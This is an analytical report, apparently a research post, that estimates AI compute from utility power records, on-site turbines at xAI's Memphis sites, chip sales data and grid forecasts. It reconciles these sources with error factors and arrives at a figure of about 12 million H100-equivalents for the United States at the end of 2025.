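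TVA's board approved the 150 MW on November 7. TVA's (2024) meeting recap mentions only a "greater than 100-megawatt firm power arrangement" and does not name the customer, so a reader would have needed press coverage to connect it with xAI. E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’* also reported that on-site gas turbines were already meeting part of the load.

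Fortune (2025) reported in January that the first 150 MW, though approved, was still not online and that MLGW was reviewing a request for 150 MW more. The utility's records still implied at most 25,000 H100s, but by mid-February the site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a similar chip with more memory.

On May 1, 2025, a new substation raised the grid supply at xAI's site to 150 MW, but the number of chips had not changed since February. The grid was replacing turbines that had been running the same machines, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). A reader of utility records would have wrongly concluded that xAI had just installed up to 49,000 H100s.

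The second 150 MW took longer than the utility expected. MLGW (2025) projected in May that it would arrive by December if TVA approved it. But TVA's board lacked a quorum that year, and in opening remarks at an October hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2025), the chair said large power requests were among the business the board could not complete. The board authorized the power on February 11, 2026, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*. TVA's (2026) recap of the meeting covers coal plants and winter storms but does not mention xAI.

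In September 2025, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW after images showed xAI replacing its chillers with cooling towers. It raised the estimate back to 340 MW from November 7, when it expected another substation to be supplying power. TVA's approval came three months after that date. Either turbines covered the difference, TVA supplied some power on other terms, or the site returned to full capacity later than Epoch AI estimates.

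Data centers in Virginia and Texas draw about half the power they contract for, so contracts there tend to overstate the number of chips. At Colossus 1, however, even xAI's power requests implied too few chips. The requests totaled 300 MW by January 2025, enough for 147,000 H100s, but a month later the site had 200,000 accelerators.

### How on-site generation hides compute

The missing power at Colossus 1 came from xAI's own generators, which MLGW did not meter. The utility said in its May 2025 update that it had no role in xAI's turbines or other power "behind the meter".

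Adding the turbines gives a much better estimate for Colossus 1. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counted 12 turbines in images from May 2026, with a combined capacity of about 198 MW. With the 300 MW from the grid, the site could use nearly 500 MW, or 356 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI estimates 340 MW, and Anthropic said the site had more than 300 MW when it agreed to rent the whole site in May 2026. The disclosed mix of 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips would need a similar amount, about 354 MW under the earlier assumptions.

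Permits would have given the wrong number of turbines at most dates. xAI ran turbines for about a year before it had a permit for any of them. In July 2025 the county health department approved 15, but xAI had installed 35, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The law center opposes the turbines, but Cleanview also reports that aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. The number later fell to 12, fewer than the 15 approved.

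Colossus 1 had 150 MW of batteries in May 2025. Batteries only return electricity they have stored, so counting them as generators would overstate how many chips the site can run continuously.

On-site power can also make an accurate meter reading misleading. xAI has agreed to cut its use of grid electricity when demand is high. During those hours it can run its servers on turbines and batteries, so its metered load could fall without any chip switching off. Grid operators often measure customers' load during those same hours, when the whole system peaks. A site's own highest reading is therefore a safer basis for a chip count than its load at the system's peak.

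Gas records may help where electricity records are inadequate. MLGW sells both gas and electricity, and according to its update, xAI paid for an eight-inch connection to the gas main beside Colossus 1. A connection of that size at a data center strongly suggests on-site generation, and metered gas use would show roughly how much electricity the turbines produced. But utilities would probably treat a single customer's gas readings as confidential too.

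### Colossus 2, a site with no grid power

xAI's second Memphis site is the extreme case. In May 2025, MLGW reported that xAI had not submitted a final request for power at Colossus 2 and was not using significant electricity or gas there. The two sides had discussed anything from 260 MW to 1.1 GW. A year later the site still had no utility power, according to Cleanview, so its utility records implied no AI chips at all. By then it had at least 220,000.

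SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, pointed out that a picture of xAI's Tennessee data center showed neither a substation nor turbines. The power came from turbines that xAI had installed just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, at a former power plant it had bought. An analyst who searched only Tennessee's permits, or looked only at images of the data center, would have missed the turbines.

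SpaceX later disclosed both chips and power for the site in its stock-market listing filing, quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. This allows a direct test of the conversion from power to chips. Epoch AI interprets the disclosed "compute power" as server power, so the table divides it by each chip's rated server power, without the IT overhead.

| Cluster | Disclosed power | Rated server power per chip | Estimated chips | Disclosed chips |
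|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (GB200) | 210 MW | 1,833 W | 115,000 | 110,000 |
| Second (GB300) | 220 MW | 1,944 W | 113,000 | 110,000 |

The estimates are 3–4% too high. If "compute power" included networking, the first estimate would be about 100,000, or 9% too low. Either estimate is close, but neither is strong evidence about actual consumption. SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, defines a similar measure as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their power draw, and notes that it does not represent actual consumption. If the company calculated the megawatts from the chip count, converting them back into a chip count was bound to give nearly the right answer.

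Cooling equipment provides a more demanding test. Images from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, which Epoch AI thought could support 200 MW. If that is all IT power, it could run 96,000 GB200s, 13% fewer than the 110,000 that SpaceX disclosed for the first cluster. xAI could also have added chillers before that cluster started in October. Cooling estimates can also help identify exaggerated claims. In early 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that images showed only about 350 MW of cooling at the site, despite claims that it had reached 1 GW.

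Turbines were a less consistent guide. Cleanview counted 27 at Southaven in late 2025, with a capacity of 495 MW. That is enough to run about 169,000 GB200s, about 50% more than the first cluster contained, presumably because xAI was installing power ahead of the next one. By mid-May 2026, Cleanview counted 59 turbines with about 1.3 GW, enough for roughly 425,000 chips. SpaceX's disclosures add up to at least 440,000 chips after the next phase, which Epoch AI estimates was completed in June. The second estimate is close, but a site that depends on turbines normally needs spare ones, so part of the agreement may be luck.

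The number of turbines was uncertain. Environmental groups that sued xAI in April 2026 believed there were 33. Mississippi's regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images a few weeks later. Some of the difference is because xAI was still adding turbines. No permit listed them because the regulator exempts trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year. In March it had approved 41 permanent generators with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW, but xAI had not installed any of these by mid-May. An analyst who relied on that permit would have estimated the installed capacity almost correctly, because the permanent generators had nearly the same total capacity as the trailer-mounted turbines. Counting both sets would have roughly doubled the estimate.

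SpaceX reported 1.0 GW of installed "Nameplate Compute Draw" at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites in early April total 830 MW of IT power, which is 17% less. If SpaceX's measure excludes networking, the comparable Epoch AI figure is about 730 MW. Chips that were installed but not yet running could explain the gap, because SpaceX counts GPUs once it has installed them, while Epoch AI waits for signs that a cluster is operating.

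### What site methods miss

When Epoch AI's database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. It now covers 99 sites in several countries, with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites held 46% of global AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the global total depends on estimates of chip sales. For every 100 H100-equivalents in the database, there could be 27 to 233 outside it.

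Some of the missing compute is at small sites. Epoch AI generally includes an American data center only if it will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete, although a site half that size can hold over 20,000 GB200s. It also focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later. An older data center whose owner replaced ordinary servers with accelerators may have no new building, permit or substation that would reveal the change.

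Some large buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard data centers can each house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but they have no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips need more power in the same space, but for now a method based on visible cooling will tend to undercount Amazon's chips.

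Mixed use causes errors in the other direction. Epoch AI had counted five conventional data centers and a tent-like building at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as AI facilities. In April 2026 an industry expert familiar with the project told Epoch AI that Meta had refitted other buildings with the 129,000 H100s, and that the tent was not for AI. Removing these buildings cut the projected compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Servers for AI and for other work need the same kinds of power and cooling equipment, so Epoch AI could not have found this error from images alone.

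Site records are least reliable for identifying who uses the chips. At Abilene, the developer, the chip owner and the user are three different companies. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand there, and Microsoft has taken the neighboring 900 MW site, so attributing all the power in the area to OpenAI would now be wrong. In Memphis, the utility's customer is xAI, but Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and an undisclosed share of Colossus 2. Cleanview reports that either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so control of hundreds of thousands of chips could pass to another company with no change in the equipment or its power supply.

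## National totals compared with chip supply

Epoch AI estimates that site records cover about half of the world's AI compute, so a national total needs to be checked against a separate source. Chip sales provide one, because the number of accelerators in use cannot exceed the number made. Sales counts come mainly from manufacturers' accounts and use no meter readings or grid applications.

### Counting the chips sold

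Epoch AI published its first count on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Without servers or cooling, the chips would draw over 10 GW. In May, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) put the total sold by the end of 2025 at around 20 million. In the May data, about 16 million had been sold by the end of September, so most of the increase probably comes from the last quarter of 2025, which the first release covered only in part.

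The total has grown quickly since then, so a sales total is of little use without a date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents. Growth at the same rate implies sales of another 19 million in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of nearly 40 million. Broadcom alone, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

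For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts from the revenue that the company reports each quarter. It splits the revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors, and then calculates

Chips sold = revenue from a model ÷ average price

If the assumed price per chip is wrong, the estimated number of chips will be wrong too. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue through October 2025 to Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 per chip that is 4.2 million chips, and at $25,000 it is 5 million.

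Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips, which is 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, which is 15% too low. These errors partly cancel in the total. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, the model gives 10.7 million H100-equivalents, 7% below the 11.6 million implied by Huang's figures.

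The other companies disclose less. For Google, Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's revenue from TPUs and divides it by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Its Amazon estimates, which it trusts least, start from a disclosure about Trainium2 volumes. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' figures. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction.

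The count is only an approximate upper limit because it leaves out smaller manufacturers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel, Nvidia's cheaper data-center cards, and anything Nvidia sold before 2022. But it includes retired chips and chips that aren't yet switched on. The omissions should have little effect on the total in H100-equivalents, because recent flagship chips make up most of it, but they have more effect on a count of individual chips.

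### From chip power to facility power

To compare sales with electricity records, Epoch AI multiplies the number of each chip by its rated power and adds an allowance for everything else:

Facility power = chips × rated power per chip × 2.5

On this basis, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. The chips themselves account for about 12 GW.

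The multiplier comes from a data center full of GB200 racks and should differ at other data centers. Under the earlier assumptions, IT power is 1.74 times chip power for a GB200 and 2.08 times for an H100. With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the multiplier ranges from 2.1 for GB200s at an efficient site to 2.9 for H100s at a less efficient one. The world total would then be 25 to 35 GW. This is the power needed to run every chip at full power simultaneously, so actual consumption would be lower.

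Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate each country's share of compute. It estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States held about 75% of capacity at the end of 2025. China's share is higher, at 18%, when measured by number of chips, because China relies more on slower ones.

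Requests in the Texas queue total 474 GW, nearly 16 times the power needed for every AI chip sold worldwide through 2025. Because these requests are for future sites, it is fairer to compare them with future chip production. Two consultancies made such comparisons in 2025, using utilities' forecasts.

### Testing utility forecasts against chip supply

The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up the forecasts that American utilities and grid operators file with FERC. Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* that forecast five-year growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW in the 2022 filings to 166 GW in the 2025 filings. They attributed about 90 GW of this growth to data centers, but had to use judgment because utilities describe their load differently. No public utility forecast separates AI from other computing.

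Wilson and colleagues then compared the utilities' figure with estimates made in other ways. In May 2024 the investment bank TD Cowen had projected, from expected chip shipments, that data centers would need 65 GW of new power by 2030. Cleanview's list of individual projects had about 60 GW due to open before 2029. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the utilities' figure was about 25 GW too high, or around 40% above the chip-based figure.

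This compares forecasts and does not measure error. Wilson and colleagues note that the utilities may be right about the amount of load but expect it too early. They also warn that market analysts don't always distinguish the capacity of the data centers open in 2030 from the power they will draw.

The filings contain another sign of exaggeration. Forecast energy use rises so fast relative to peak demand that the added load would have to average 96% of its peak. Large data centers in Dominion's territory averaged 82% in 2024. Wilson and colleagues call a figure near 100% unrealistic but suspect that some utilities assume it. Growth in off-peak use by other customers also raises the 96% figure.

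LBNL's newer shipment data give a result similar to TD Cowen's. Smith and colleagues expect data-center consumption to have risen by 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, and to reach 649 TWh in 2030. The 415 TWh increase equals an average load of 47 GW, or a peak of about 58 GW at Dominion's 82% load factor. However, combining all of LBNL's high assumptions gives about 85 GW, so 90 GW is not far outside the range a shipment-based model can produce.

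In *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (2025), the consultancy London Economics International added up data-center demand forecasts from grid operators and other planning authorities covering about 77% of the American power market. The firm says that meeting these forecasts would take 90% of global chip supply through 2030, even if chip manufacturing grew quickly, and calls this unrealistic.

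The American Public Power Association notes that London Economics International prepared *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which has voiced concern about data centers' effects on the environment. The client had an interest in the report's conclusion, but the comparison is reasonable.

The 90% should be compared with the share these areas would otherwise be expected to receive, since the United States already takes most of the world's AI compute. If the country keeps taking 78%, and 77% of that goes to the areas in the study, those areas will receive about 60% of world supply. The forecasts would then be about 1.5 times too high. Grid Strategies found a similar ratio of 1.4, but the two results aren't fully independent, because both firms used planning forecasts from many of the same grid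 operators.

Other estimates from the time were also lower than the utilities' figure. The trade publication CIO Dive cited a Department of Energy report estimating that 100 GW of new peak capacity would be needed by 2030, half of it for data centers. CIO Dive also cited scenarios from Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker, in which AI needs 16 to 65 GW.

### Two objections to the chip-supply test

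Chip supply has grown a great deal since TD Cowen and London Economics made their projections. Epoch AI's figures imply that world sales in 2025 were about 13 million H100-equivalents, two-thirds of the total sold by the end of that year. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the chips sold in 2025 probably account for less than two-thirds of the 30 GW, perhaps 18 GW. If three-quarters of them went to the United States, it received chips needing 13.5 GW that year.

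If sales measured in watts stayed constant, the next five years would add another 67 GW, almost exactly TD Cowen's figure. If they grew by 20% a year, the five-year total would be about 120 GW, and sites that peaked at 80% of their rated power would draw 96 GW, more than the utilities' 90 GW. Growth so far has been much faster than 20%. Epoch AI estimates that added computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 and grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Watts have grown more slowly than compute, but the gap isn't large enough to change the conclusion.

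Chip supply was a good reason to doubt the utilities' national forecast in mid-2025, but it is now a weak one. Shortages of power plants, grid connections or money could still limit construction. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and argues that this spending can't keep multiplying without dramatic changes in the economy.

Forecasts from outside the utilities have also risen. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) reports that EPRI raised its 2030 forecast by 55–65% from its 2024 estimate. But Rhodium says that forecasts based on interconnection requests are too high, and that analysts disagree so widely partly because some use these requests and others use hardware shipments.

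The other objection is that not all data-center load is AI, so converting a whole forecast into AI chips overstates the number required. This matters less for growth than for totals, because the LBNL projections show the number of conventional servers rising only slightly by 2030. AI servers, with their cooling and networks, account for roughly four-fifths of the added consumption. If London Economics had counted all the growth as AI, applying that share would lower its 90% figure to about 72%.

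### LBNL's accelerators and Epoch AI's H100-equivalents

LBNL and Epoch AI appear to disagree widely about 2024. Smith and colleagues at LBNL count just over 7 million accelerators shipped that year for use in American data centers. Epoch AI reports that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that additions that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. With a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, worldwide additions in 2024 must have been about 5 million. The 72% American share would be 3.6 million, about half of LBNL's count.

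Most of the gap comes from differences in what they count:

- **Unit.** LBNL counts each chip as one, however slow it is.
- **Country.** Epoch AI's total is for the world. LBNL's GPUs are American, but its 1.9 million ASICs are the entire world supply.
- **Chip type.** Nearly half of those ASICs are Meta's in-house chips, which Epoch AI doesn't track. It also sets sales of Nvidia's cheaper L40 card to zero.

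Nvidia's sales limit how many of LBNL's 5.1 million GPUs can be top models. Nvidia's computing revenue was about $102 billion in the fiscal year that roughly matches 2024. If 80% of that came from H100s and H200s at $28,200 each, the company sold about 2.9 million of them worldwide. If three-quarters of those are in LBNL's count, they account for 2.2 million, or 43%, of its GPUs. Smith and colleagues say these two models dominated the mix, which can be true if they were the largest group, but the remaining 2.9 million GPUs in LBNL's count must have been other models.

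LBNL's figures can then be converted roughly into H100-equivalents. Suppose the other GPUs were worth 0.3 of an H100 on average and the ASICs 0.4:

2.2 million + (2.9 million × 0.3) + (1.9 million × 0.4) = 3.8 million

This is close to Epoch AI's 3.6 million. The two weights are guesses, though. Halving both gives 3.0 million, and raising both by half gives 4.6 million. The two sources could therefore both be right, but the calculation is too uncertain to confirm it.

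Some estimates of chip supply do disagree. Omdia forecasts many more ASICs worldwide than IDC does, though Omdia may be including chips that aren't for AI. Epoch AI's model gives a figure for Blackwell that is 15% below Nvidia's disclosure. Both gaps are well below a factor of two.

Stocks are harder to reconcile than yearly shipments. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 4.8 million H100-equivalents had been sold to American users by the end of 2024, including 1.2 million before 2024. LBNL's stock contains about 2.7 million accelerated servers from before 2024, which would hold 5 to 13 million accelerators at two to five each. For the two sources to agree, the average older chip would have to be worth only 0.1 to 0.2 of an H100. That is plausible if most were small cards, but the next calculation must account for the electricity those cards still use.

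### An estimate for the United States at the end of 2025

The route from chip sales is short. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by December 31, 2025. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million were operating. The United States had roughly 75% of them:

16 million × 0.75 = 12 million H100-equivalents.

The electricity-based estimate starts with LBNL's figure of 234 TWh for 2025. Smith and colleagues project growth of 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh. Consumption at the end of 2025 was therefore running at about 266 TWh a year (the geometric mean of the two), or 30.4 GW.

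The next step is to estimate AI servers' share of this power. LBNL's 2024 report attributed just under a quarter of national data-center consumption in 2023 to GPU servers, and the Update projects that AI servers will account for 55% in 2030. If the share was still about a quarter in 2024, AI servers must account for about two-thirds of the growth from 2024 to 2030 to reach that projection. Applying that fraction to the growth through the end of 2025 gives a share of 37%.

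The conversion needs two more figures. Under the LBNL assumptions used earlier, AI servers draw an average of 36% of their rated power. Epoch AI uses 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power for a typical mix of Nvidia chips. Removing the IT overhead factor of 1.14 raises this to 1,077 per megawatt of server power.

30.4 GW × 0.37 = 11.2 GW average draw of AI servers

11.2 GW ÷ 0.36 = 31 GW rated server power

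31,000 MW × 1,077 = 33 million H100-equivalents.

This total can't be right, because it is nearly three times the estimate from chip sales and well above the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. An analyst with only the electricity figures would have no reason to reject it, since every input came from a reputable source and none looks absurd.

### Combining the errors

Each estimate is a product of several uncertain numbers, so it is easiest to describe their errors as factors. A factor of 1.5 means that the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is

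*F* = exp(√[(ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + …])

Multiplying the factors would exaggerate the uncertainty, because independent errors rarely all go in the same direction. The ranges below are judgments meant to cover roughly 90% of the possibilities.

| Route | Input | Value | Factor | Share of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | World sales | 20 million | 1.25 | 39% |
| | Delay before use | One quarter | 1.3 | 54% |
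| | American share | 75% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Electricity | Data-center power | 30.4 GW | 1.3 | 17% |
| | AI servers' share | 37% | 1.5 | 40% |
| | Average draw | 36% of rating | 1.4 | 27% |
| | Compute per megawatt | 1,077 | 1.3 | 17% |

The range for world sales, a factor of 1.25, is narrower than Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.5 because errors for different chips should partly cancel and the model's estimate came within 7% of the figure Nvidia disclosed. The range for the delay runs from immediate use, which gives 20 million operating chips, to a wait of two quarters, which gives 12 million.

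The range for AI's share runs from a quarter, its 2023 level, to the 55% LBNL projects for 2030. If idle servers drew 40% of their rated power, double LBNL's main assumption, average draw would be close to 50% of the rating. Each megawatt of server power would supply 784 H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s and about 1,380 if all were GB200s.

The combined factor is 1.43 for chip sales and 1.9 for electricity. The estimates become

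Chip sales: 12 million, with a range of 8 to 17 million

Electricity: 33 million, with a range of 17 to 63 million.

The ranges meet only at their edges. The delay before use contributes most to the error in the first estimate, and AI's share of the electricity contributes most to the error in the second. AI's share can't explain the gap on its own, though, because reducing it to a quarter would still leave about 23 million.

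Nearly all the difference between the two estimates comes from the number of megawatts of AI servers, since both use similar figures for compute per megawatt. The 12 GW of chips sold worldwide would sit in servers with a total rating of about 20 GW. After allowing for the delay and the American share, about 12 GW of that server capacity was operating in the United States, compared with 31 GW from the electricity route.

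Part of the extra 19 GW may be real equipment that adds little compute. LBNL's count of AI servers includes machines with old accelerators, small cards or no accelerators, while Epoch AI counts mainly flagship chips sold since 2022. The rest could come from several moderate errors in the same direction. If AI's share were 30%, average draw 45% and compute per megawatt 800, the electricity-based estimate would be 16 million, within the range from chip sales.

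The formula also treats AI's share and average draw as independent, but in LBNL's model the share depends on the draw. LBNL calculates AI electricity from the assumed draw of each server, so a higher draw would also raise AI's share, and the two changes would largely cancel in the chip count. The share and the draw would be independent if the share came from metered data.

The 12 million figure is the better estimate, and it shouldn't be averaged with the electricity-based estimate, which world sales rule out. The electricity-based estimate is mainly useful for identifying which of its inputs need to be improved.

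### Which sources are independent

Many of the available totals share a source. LBNL and the IEA both start from IDC's shipment figures to estimate electricity use, so the comparison above is partly between two counts of chip sales. Those counts also share a method. IDC and Epoch AI both estimate revenue and divide by an assumed price, so an error in the average price assumed for Nvidia's chips could affect both. Huang's disclosure is valuable because it gives the number of chips directly.

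The customs data come from a different kind of record, but they are mostly evidence about where chips went. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is not fully independent of chip sales data, because it uses Nvidia's sales mix to convert OpenAI's disclosed power into chips.

Utility forecasts are independent of chip counts because they start from customers' requests, but they include duplicate and speculative projects. Cleanview's project list is less independent of the utility forecasts than TD Cowen's chip-based projection is, because the same developers' plans can appear in both the list and the forecasts.

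The electricity use that data-center operators publish is the best substitute for LBNL's total. Kamiya and Coroamă's range for the United States in 2023, 120–195 TWh, has a geometric midpoint of 153 TWh, 9% below LBNL's revised figure for that year. Using that midpoint would lower the electricity-based estimate from 33 million to about 30 million, still more than the world had bought. The larger uncertainties, in AI's share of the electricity and the servers' average power draw, would remain.
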